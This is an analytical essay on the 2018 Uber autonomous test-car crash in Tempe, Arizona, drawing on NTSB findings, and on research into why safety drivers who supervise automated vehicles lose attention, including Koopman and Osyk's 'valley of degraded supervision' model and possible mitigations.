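Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The fear had some basis: in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. (The investigators do not say how many of these followed hard braking.)

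If the hazard was still there after one second and the ADS could avoid the collision within its limits, it braked hard, up to those limits. If it could not avoid the collision, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the collision less violent.

Uber left anything beyond the limits to the safety driver, including braking to soften an unavoidable crash. The investigators report no separate reason for this choice. It may have come from the same worry, since a false alarm can also look like a sudden, unavoidable crash. Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier federal finding that Uber had disabled automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining that suppression with a system that would not brake to soften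 a crash, which removed protection that the trial needed.

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the ADS recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that even if it had braked at once instead of a second later, within both limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept the deceleration low for most of the distance. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20. With that limit and no suppression, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

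### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo left the factory with its own collision warning and AEB, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off while its ADS was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other and partly because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had solved both problems by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances.

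Volvo simulated how its warning and braking systems would have responded. It modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles, because investigators could not determine her exact movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

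These results should be treated with some caution because Volvo was assessing its own product, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, the AEB could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. The NTSB also said the system could reduce the vehicle's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph.

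A physical test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the same speed toward a motorised dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. So the factory system would probably have saved Herzberg, or at least reduced the force of the impact, even if Uber's ADS had been no better and the safety driver no more attentive.

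### What the safety driver was doing

The SUV spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time it was moving. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where it happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost exactly when the ADS was tracking Herzberg.

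Records from a video service show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to communicate with the ADS, but its log shows no activity at that time. The cabin camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before the drive. The phone's screen was out of the camera's view, so investigators inferred what she was looking at from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

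The operator could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated driving system (ADS) sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. On Mill Avenue, the ADS sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, which might or might not have been soon enough.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The range depends on when the driver would first have looked at her. The SUV was finishing a curve when its automated driving system detected her, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lanes. The SUV reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site. The estimate seems low, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for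 a full stop from the time to impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that keeps its speed. At the braking rate police measured, a stop from 44 mph takes only about 70 feet.

People disagreed at first about whether anyone could have seen Herzberg in the dark. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and in the dashcam video she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but that distance is far longer than a driver would have needed. GearBrain's *Uber not criminally liable for self-driving car death, say Arizona prosecutors* reports that a police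 account described the crash as "entirely avoidable".

### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside the driver with a laptop and noted anything unusual the car did. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet that needed only one or two taps, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Uber told investigators that this change allowed it to run more test cars.

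The second person would have been another pair of eyes on the road, though watching it was not their job. Having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. The change gave the remaining driver more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

Uber filmed the safety driver in each car. Managers were supposed to check recordings at random, but they did so infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The checks still found 18 drivers who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

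Finding 18 violations with so little checking should have prompted Uber to check more. But the company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was the safety of road tests. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had other work and no experience in safety management. The NTSB also found that Uber applied its drug-testing rules only sporadically, had no programme for managing fatigue and did not ask drivers to sign the phone policy, which was part of a larger booklet. It concluded that Uber's safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation manages risk, was inadequate.

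### Where responsibility lies

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and monitor the ADS, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed contributing factors, starting with Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's safety culture. The other two factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault, so its findings are not a verdict on who was to blame.

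In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors analyst Marc Green argues that the driver inevitably became less vigilant after completing the same route 72 times without incident. He finds it inexplicable that the investigators recognised this and still named her as the cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the driver's mind. On his website, Visual Expert, he criticises the police reconstruction for ignoring evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers.

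This objection gets some support from the investigators, who call Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and say that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. If such distraction is typical, a company that creates the conditions for it can expect it to happen.

But the safety driver started streaming about three minutes before the SUV reached a public road, so the automation could not yet have lulled her on that trip, although earlier trips may have taught her that she could get away with it. She knew that Uber prohibited phones. Even if her attention was bound to drift, she did not have to put on a television show, and the investigators also describe her longest look away as deliberate.

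Herzberg's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Arizona law required her to give way, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. She could have seen the SUV's headlights from 350 feet away, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicates impairment. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety. But a brick path across the median looked as if it were meant for walking. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

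In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the pedestrian's behaviour as an explanation. He points out that children and distracted people cross streets every day, and that drivers must do their best not to hit them. He argues that the public has no duty to stay ready to jump out of the way of a test car. This seems right as a standard for a trial. Herzberg's decision helps explain why she was in the road, but a company that tests in a city has to plan for people who make such decisions.

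Koopman also dismisses the importance of the classification failure. He argues that Uber was driving the car to find defects, so everyone should have expected some. If defects were a reason to keep a car off the road, no one could test an imperfect ADS there. The car's safety depended on a person correcting its mistakes. He therefore separates the safety of the technology from the safety of the testing, and thinks the crash was a failure of the testing. For the same reason, he does not want to blame Vasquez alone. If Uber dismissed her and changed nothing else, the next driver would slip into the same habits. He thinks the company's safety culture has to change.

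This argument is persuasive for defects that nobody knew about, but Uber knew about the weakness with jaywalkers, because it already trained its drivers to deal with them. A developer does not need to expose the public to a defect it already knows about. It can repair the defect first, or test at a lower speed. Koopman also says that the disabled AEB is beside the point, because switching it on would have improved the odds without guaranteeing that nobody died. But that is true of every safeguard, including a good safety culture. Action suppression and the disabled AEB were decisions about how to run the trial, so they belong on the testing side of his own distinction.

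Vasquez could have prevented this crash by watching the road, but Uber also had several ways to prevent it, most of which would have protected people near its other test cars too. The company's failings therefore matter more for reducing the risk of a trial, whatever one thinks of the driver's conduct. Arizona could have required some of the same precautions, but it had set almost no conditions for tests with a person on board.

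### The criminal cases

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the office had previously worked with Uber, on a public safety campaign according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back for a decision about Vasquez. She also warned that the dashcam video probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person at the wheel should have been able to see.

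Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction can become a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

At the hearing, her lawyers gave a different account of the phones. Newsday reports that they said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, her employer's own software distracted her. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee, and said a crash had been "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Because she pleaded guilty,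 neither account was tested at trial.

Fortune reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme. The person who was criminally punished had the least control over how the trial was run. A prosecutor can more easily prove that one person looked away than that a company's many ordinary decisions amount to a crime, but it is unclear from Polk's letter whether this influenced her.

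### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, after one internal and one external review. It limited its tests to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again. The one at the wheel only watched the road, for at most four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department independent of the engineers, hired people with experience in safety management to run it, and let any employee request a halt to testing. It also began to build a safety management system, a formal method for finding and controlling risks that is common in aviation. The company expected this to take four to five years.

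After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking on while its own automated driving system was driving. Uber's system now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also phased out action suppression and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of these changes before Herzberg's death.

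Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but this was at 25 mph on a single mile of road. That result does not show that Uber could have safely removed action suppression in early 2018, at 45 mph and with less mature software.

Engineers also fed the sensor data from the crash to a version of the software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross. It started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault that killed her, but much weaker evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians, because the engineers had studied this crash for months and could hardly have released a version that failed on it. By June 2026, Uber was investing $500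 million in Nuro, a self-driving company, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026).

### What a single crash can establish

An investigation this detailed can establish how a failure happened, which a crash rate cannot. In Tempe, the safeguards failed together because Uber had made them all depend on the driver. It had suppressed the automated driving system's braking and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, relying on her to act instead. It had also removed the colleague beside her and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. Each decision may have looked tolerable on its own, but together they left Herzberg with only one person's attention to protect her. Other developers can look for the same pattern in their own trials without waiting for more deaths.

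The case also shows that a clean record on a familiar road offers little reassurance. Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before a person pushing a bicycle, a distracted driver and the software's weaknesses coincided.

One death is very little evidence of how dangerous test cars are. If a fleet has had one death, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number expected over the distance it drove runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Koopman puts the American rate at roughly one pedestrian death per 500 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 1 percent chance of killing a pedestrian in its first 5 million miles. A death so early in testing therefore suggests that the risk was higher than in ordinary driving, but it cannot show how much higher. The evidence is weaker still when one includes all the other companies that were testing at the time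 and had killed nobody. Koopman also uses the American rate to argue against comparing one test death with the roughly 100 deaths that human drivers cause each day, because test fleets had driven so little that he would expect no deaths if they were as safe as ordinary traffic.

The case also cannot show which missing safeguard mattered most. A second employee, a working AEB or a manager who watched the recordings might each have saved Herzberg, but only the AEB can readily be tested in simulation or on a track. The judgement about safety culture is even harder to check. Investigators examined one company closely, after a death, and some of what they found, such as the neglected drug tests, had no part in the crash. They did not look as closely at companies whose cars had killed no one, and some of those may have been just as careless but luckier. Uber checked the recordings so seldom that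 it is unclear whether Vasquez's 34 percent was unusual even among its own safety drivers.

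## Why safety drivers stop paying attention, and what that does to the risk

Experiments on people who supervise machines show that attention can fail even without a phone as a distraction. Some participants look away, and a few fall asleep. Others watch a hazard approach and wait for the car to deal with it. A cabin camera can detect a driver who looks away or dozes, but a driver who is waiting for the car to act looks attentive until it is too late to intervene.

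### Watching for something that seldom happens

Research on the problem began with radar operators. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Mackworth found that people who watch for infrequent signals detect fewer of them over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off. The decline is most likely when a task demands little and seldom calls for action, as supervising a good ADS does.

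According to the review, drivers may stop paying attention because concentrating on an undemanding task tires them, or because their minds wander, partly to ward off boredom. The remedy depends on the cause, since rest should help with tiredness and extra activity with boredom. A driver whose mind has wandered needs time to work out what is happening on the road, and *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that an unexpected failure may not leave that time.

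Automation complacency, by contrast, comes from the machine's good record. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) summarises research by Raja Parasuraman and others on people who monitor automated equipment. Operators who have seen a machine work properly for a long time check it less and often respond very poorly when it first fails. A pooled analysis of 18 studies, mostly from aviation and industrial control, found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of what was going on and worse at recovering from a fault.

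These studies concern cockpits and control rooms, but simulated driving gives similar results. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people watched for hazards for 40 minutes, either while driving or while supervising an automated car. Both groups detected fewer hazards as time passed. Only the supervisors became worse at telling hazards from harmless events, and they also raised more false alarms. This rules out the explanation that they could still recognize hazards as well as before and had only become reluctant to respond.

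Of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table, 18 used simulators, and no drive lasted more than an hour. A safety driver works for months, often on the same streets, and an error can kill someone. The studies provide little evidence of how those conditions affect attention.

### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

Victor and his colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, ran three experiments on a Swedish test track to test whether reminders and instructions could keep supervisors engaged. The 106 participants were Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another car, mostly at 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an object in the lane when the XC90 was about three seconds from reaching it.

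At 70 km/h a car covers 58 metres in three seconds, and it needs a little over 20 metres to stop under hard braking. By this rough calculation, a participant had almost two seconds to react, and could also steer. The object had been briefly visible in a curve 14 seconds before the XC90 reached it.

In the first experiment, the car braked by itself for a dummy car. The 30 participants had brief instructions to supervise, and nothing reminded them to watch the road. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 looked away for more than eight. The longest look away, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds. One participant was asleep when the dummy car appeared. Only one participant steered before the automatic braking began.

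In the second experiment, the researchers gave 16 new participants a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to intervene. A warning appeared if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and a sterner one after seven. This time the object was a full garbage bag, and the car would not brake for it. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds during the drive, but five of the 16 hit the bag. All five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds, but none had a hand on the wheel.

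The third experiment tested stronger precautions on 60 people. They took a 30-minute class, usually some days beforehand, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road and showed a video of how to respond. Half of them also received reminders to hold the wheel. Nine of the 30 people with these reminders crashed into the bag or the dummy car, compared with seven of the 30 without them. The groups are too small to show that holding the wheel made crashes more likely, but it did not reliably prevent them.

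| Experiment | Participants | Precautions | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions | The car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | Class, reminders to watch the road | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | Class, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 people crashed (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 39 percent). Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the threat but expected the car to handle it. In interviews, most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they had to act. People who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not.

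The conclusion is plausible, but the trust ratings may be biased. Participants gave them after the event, when those who had just driven into a garbage bag had a reason to say that the car had seemed trustworthy. Looking away also still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced off the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the object. Some crashes probably involved both a glance away and a wrong expectation.

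The setting may also have inflated the number of crashes. Participants knew they were in a study, with a backup driver in the car and no other traffic. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Few people would reason that way about a pedestrian. None of the groups drove manually, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit the same bag in an ordinary car.

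Even so, they are hard to dismiss as evidence about road trials. The participants had just been told that the car could not do something, yet after half an hour of smooth driving a quarter of them still left it to the car.

### Falling asleep

Supervising also makes people sleepier than driving does. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues tested 59 people in three simulator studies at a NASA laboratory (*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, 2021). Each person spent about 48 minutes driving and about 48 minutes supervising with their hands on the wheel. Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, a sign that someone is falling asleep.

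In the first study, participants averaged 14.5 of these movements while supervising and 5.0 while driving. In the second, which repeated the first with new participants, the averages were 6.9 and 0.8. In the third, participants listened to music of their choice and averaged 5.8 and 0.8. After supervising, participants in all three studies rated themselves more than a point sleepier on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

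They also took a five-minute reaction test after each drive. Over a third of them were at least 15 milliseconds slower after supervising, which the researchers compare to the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre. The delay is less alarming than that comparison suggests, since a car at 45 mph travels only 30 centimetres in 15 milliseconds. Lapses, or responses that take over half a second, are more worrying. In the repeat study, people averaged 1.7 lapses after supervising and 0.6 after driving. The group with music showed no such difference, although its members still felt sleepier.

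Participants in these studies followed their normal routines and slept about six hours a night, so they were probably already tired and it showed only when they supervised the car instead of driving it. But they could not take control of the simulated car while it drove itself. A safety driver may have to brake at any moment, and so has more reason to stay awake.

Brain recordings also suggest that supervising a self-driving car is more tiring than driving. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulator for an hour and supervise it for another hour. While supervising, participants showed stronger brain rhythms of the kinds that researchers associate with fatigue, and their eyes were closed more of the time. Both signs increased during each hour. They indicate fatigue but do not measure how many hazards a person would miss.

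However, a study in a real car found no difference in sleepiness between ordinary driving and constant supervision, which is what a safety driver does. For *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 23 people in a Volkswagen prototype on a test track in Stuttgart. Each person took three 17-minute rides. In one they drove, in another they supervised constantly, ready to step in, and in the other the car was supposed to alert them in advance if they needed to take over. They were sleepier than in ordinary driving only when they expected the car to alert them.

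This might mean that people stay alert when they know that no warning will come. It might also mean that 17 minutes was too short for the participants to get bored, since none of them had been in an automated vehicle before. Either way, the study is a reason not to assume that a safety driver will be drowsy within 15 minutes.

### Trained and paid operators

Unlike most of these volunteers, safety drivers are selected and trained by companies that pay them to watch and can dismiss them if they don't. But they have had far longer to learn that the car usually drives safely without their help.

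MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, wrote that "humans make poor safety drivers", citing in part drivers' lack of formal training in their automated systems. That reason applies much less to professionals than to car owners. Waymo's early experience is more relevant. Its volunteer test drivers were told to pay attention but often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022). However, because these drivers were volunteers, the finding may not hold for professionals.

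The most useful direct study is *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), which followed all eight operators of a small shuttle fleet in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles ran on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb, averaging only about 13 km/h. The operators were qualified bus drivers with four days of extra training, and they could normally take short breaks when they needed them.

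Over two months, operators slept less than six hours before 27 percent of their shifts, but they rated themselves as sleepy on only about 1 percent of shifts. That is much less sleepiness than the simulator studies would suggest.

The operators' visual checks were less reassuring. The researchers fitted the operators with eye-tracking glasses for the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. For six places on the route, they had worked out in advance where an operator needed to look, such as toward a road from which traffic could come. The operators nearly always looked ahead, but they failed to look left in 21 percent of the cases where they should have, right in 38 percent and behind in 58 percent.

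Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the operators divided their glances in almost the same way in the last hour as in the first. Most had worked on the route for over a year, and they may have learned to rely on the shuttle to monitor the sides and rear. Ahlström and colleagues suggest overreliance as one cause. But eye-tracking glasses cannot show what people notice in their peripheral vision, and the study did not record the same drivers in an ordinary bus, where they might have skipped some of the same glances.

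No accident happened during the recorded laps. Staff reported that at other times shuttles had run red lights and driven over obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so the operators did not always step in. The researchers consider their results a best case because the employer had handpicked healthy, dedicated drivers and scheduled their work carefully, which a larger service might not do.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven people acted as safety drivers on real streets in Sydney. A camera recorded which way each person's head was turned, and the researchers compared this with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. At a busy junction, they classified attention as low on 10 of 25 laps. They report that attention declined as people became used to the car.

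The study was a test of the monitoring system, so the decline in attention it recorded does not directly show complacency on the road. The researchers had no separate measure of attention to check the system against. Earlier research had led them to expect a decline, so they took the one they found as a sign that the system worked. The result therefore cannot also count as independent support for that research.

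Trained operators seem able to stay awake under good conditions, but how well they watch is less certain. Nobody in Linköping or Sydney measured how often an operator fails to correct a dangerous error, which is what matters most to a bystander.

### How a better car can make a more dangerous trial

That missing quantity is at the centre of a model by Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat the car and its supervisor as one system. Let f be the number of dangerous ADS failures per mile, and m the probability that the supervisor does not deal with a failure correctly and in time. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is then

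R = f × m

Koopman and Osyk argue that m rises as f falls, because a supervisor who seldom has to act becomes worse at it. If they are right, improvements to the software do not make the trial safer in proportion, as they would if m were constant.

Improving the ADS can make a trial more dangerous if the safety driver becomes less attentive, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an early version fails dangerously once per 100 miles, and its alert safety driver misses 1 failure in 10,000. In a million miles, the ADS fails 10,000 times and the driver misses one failure. A later version fails only once per 10,000 miles, but the driver now misses 1 failure in 50. In a million miles, it fails 100 times and the driver misses two failures, twice as many as before.

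If failures become 100 times rarer, the trial gets safer only if the driver's chance of missing one grows less than a hundredfold. In this example, the driver would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100. Growing inattention can't offset rarer failures forever, because m, the chance of missing a failure, can't exceed 1. If a later version fails once in 10 million miles and the driver misses half of its failures, a million miles would produce an average of only 0.05 uncorrected failures.

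Koopman and Osyk divide this progression into five regions.

| How often the ADS fails | What the supervisor can do | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerously, every few seconds | Should stop the test | The car should not be on a public road |
| Moderately often, with long harmless stretches between | Stays alert, because another failure is likely within minutes | Clumsy responses, and eventually fatigue |
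| Infrequently | Tends to lose focus | Failures are still common enough to matter, and the supervisor is no longer reliable |
| Very infrequently, and the ADS detects most of its own failures | Can cope even if fairly disengaged, given a warning | The warning may come too late |
| Almost never | Has nothing to do | The belief that the car never fails may be wrong |

Koopman and Osyk consider the middle region the most dangerous and call the dip in safety there the "valley of degraded supervision." A developer has to pass through it as its software improves. They argue that the developer should make supervision stricter at this stage, and can relax it only when the ADS alone is nearly as safe as a human driver. It would be natural to relax supervision sooner, as the car gets better, which Uber did when it took the second employee out of its test cars.

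Converting miles to hours suggests the valley begins early. At an average of 25 mph, one failure per 100 miles is one every four hours, already far less frequent than the "seconds or minutes" that Koopman and Osyk have in mind for an alert supervisor. One failure per 10,000 miles is one every 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time driving. My invented figure of 1 miss in 10,000 for the early version is therefore probably optimistic.

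The model uses one number for all failures, even though a car that drifts slowly out of its lane gives the supervisor more time to react than one that ignores a pedestrian. It also leaves out harmless mistakes, such as needless braking, which supervisors respond to as well. Frequent harmless mistakes might keep a driver alert for the rare dangerous failure, so engineers who fixed them first could raise m without lowering f.

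### What would test the model

Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical. They show how safety could get worse before it gets better, but they aren't based on measurements of how m changes with f. The experiments on vigilance and complacency support the assumption that m rises as f falls, but mostly by comparing supervisors with drivers. Testing the model requires comparing supervisors whose cars fail at different rates. Without that comparison, we can't say how deep the valley is or whether a particular fleet is in it. If m rises slowly enough, there is no valley, and each improvement in the software makes the trial safer.

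Measuring the rate of uncorrected failures by counting them on the road would take too long. In the example of two per million miles, estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 failures, or 48 million miles of driving. All the test cars in California would need more than five years to drive that far, and the software would change many times in that period. Each failure would also put someone in danger.

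Response times are easier to collect, because every takeover supplies one. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how drivers respond when automated steering fails without warning. The delay depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about. They used these measurements to model the spread of response times, and the model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The spread matters more than the average here, because a safety driver who usually reacts in one second may sometimes take four, which can be long enough for someone to be killed.

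Developers could apply a similar analysis to their own records. For each takeover, they would need to know when the hazard became visible, when the driver responded, how much time was left, and how long before that the driver last had to act. If responses get slower as the gaps between takeovers lengthen, m is probably rising. The takeover records would miss failures that neither the driver nor the software noticed and that happened to cause no harm, so engineers would also have to search the recordings for those.

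A controlled experiment would give cleaner evidence. Researchers could assign trained drivers to cars that fail once an hour, once a day or once a week on a closed track, and count how many failures the drivers miss over several months. This would be slow and expensive, but much cheaper than 48 million miles of driving.

### Putting a second person in the car

A developer that cannot measure m can still try to lower it, most obviously by adding a second person to watch for failures. If each person missed 1 failure in 50, independently of the other, both would miss only 1 in 2,500, and the two uncorrected failures per million miles in the example would fall to 0.04.

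The two people's lapses are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same good record and sit through the same dull hours, and each may rely on the other. If the second person catches only half of what the first one misses, the rate falls from two to one, which is still a real gain but far smaller than independence would give. The second person also needs time to get the driver to act, unless they have their own brake.

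How much a second person in the car helps depends largely on what that person does. The second employee Uber originally put in its test cars was not there to watch the road. In the Volvo experiments, two researchers rode with each participant. They did not chat, but one of them asked about every six minutes how sleepy the participant felt. Participants still looked away for long periods, and one fell asleep, so company alone does not keep everyone alert. A colleague whose job is to watch the road and talk about it might do better, but none of these experiments tested this.

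### Watching the driver's eyes

Gaze monitoring has better evidence behind it. In the Volvo experiments, participants without reminders had their eyes on the road for 76 percent of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before they reached the object. With reminders, the figure was 93 percent. Long looks away almost disappeared. (The participants with reminders also had fuller instructions, so the reminders may not deserve all the credit.)

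A system like this would probably have caught the safety driver in Tempe within minutes. But it has limits, because people in the same experiments crashed even with their eyes on the road. The operators in Linköping looked ahead almost every time they needed to, but they neglected the sides and rear. A monitor that checks only whether operators look ahead would not have detected this.

The Sydney system was designed for this second problem. It compares the direction of the driver's head with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians around the car to determine whether the driver has turned toward them. But it gets those positions from the car's sensors. If the ADS has failed to detect a pedestrian, the monitor can't determine whether the driver has turned toward that person, which is when the driver's attention matters most.

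### Shorter drives and managed fatigue

After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a break for safety drivers after two hours. This is a sensible limit on exhaustion, but it comes too late to prevent most of the vigilance decrement, which happens in the first 15 minutes.

In the Linköping trial, driving without a break seems to have tired the operators more than the length of the shift did, which favours frequent breaks over short shifts. Their sleepiness ratings rose by about one point on the nine-point scale in each hour of continuous driving, but were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first, though their blinks were slightly longer by then, which is another sign of fatigue. There were only eight operators, and they drove the shuttles on at most about three working days in five.

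*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro and colleagues, 2022) proposes a broader programme to prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue in Waymo's test drivers. Ahlström and colleagues list its parts, which include education, rules for reporting tiredness, checks on alertness during the drive, extra tasks to keep drivers engaged, and schedules that adapt to the driver. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022), Waymo gives other work to drivers who are too tired to drive safely that day. This matters because drivers who would lose a day's pay for reporting tiredness have a reason to hide it.

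Good management of this kind probably explains some of the low sleepiness in Linköping, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much. It does not address complacency, because a rested driver can still trust the car too much. The Linköping operators missed many necessary glances while wide awake.

Extra tasks are harder to judge. Music reduced lapses in the NASA studies, and a simple task might do the same for a bored driver. But anything that occupies the mind can also slow the response to a failure, as Mole and colleagues found, and a task on a screen, such as the one on Uber's tablet, takes the driver's eyes off the road.

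### Training with deliberate faults

In the Volvo class, 16 of 60 participants crashed even though they had been told and shown what the car could not do. This suggests that relying on instruction alone is risky. However, the participants had no chance to practise, whereas professional training usually includes practice, as Uber's did even before the Tempe crash.

Developers can go further and inject faults, deliberately making the car misbehave while a driver supervises it. On a closed track, this lets drivers practise recognising a failure and choosing between the brake and the wheel. It also gives the developer a direct estimate of m. Continuing the practice throughout a driver's employment may counteract the inattention that the car's good record encourages. In Koopman and Osyk's terms, the driver would experience the failure rate of an immature car, while the public would be exposed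 to the failure rate of a mature car.

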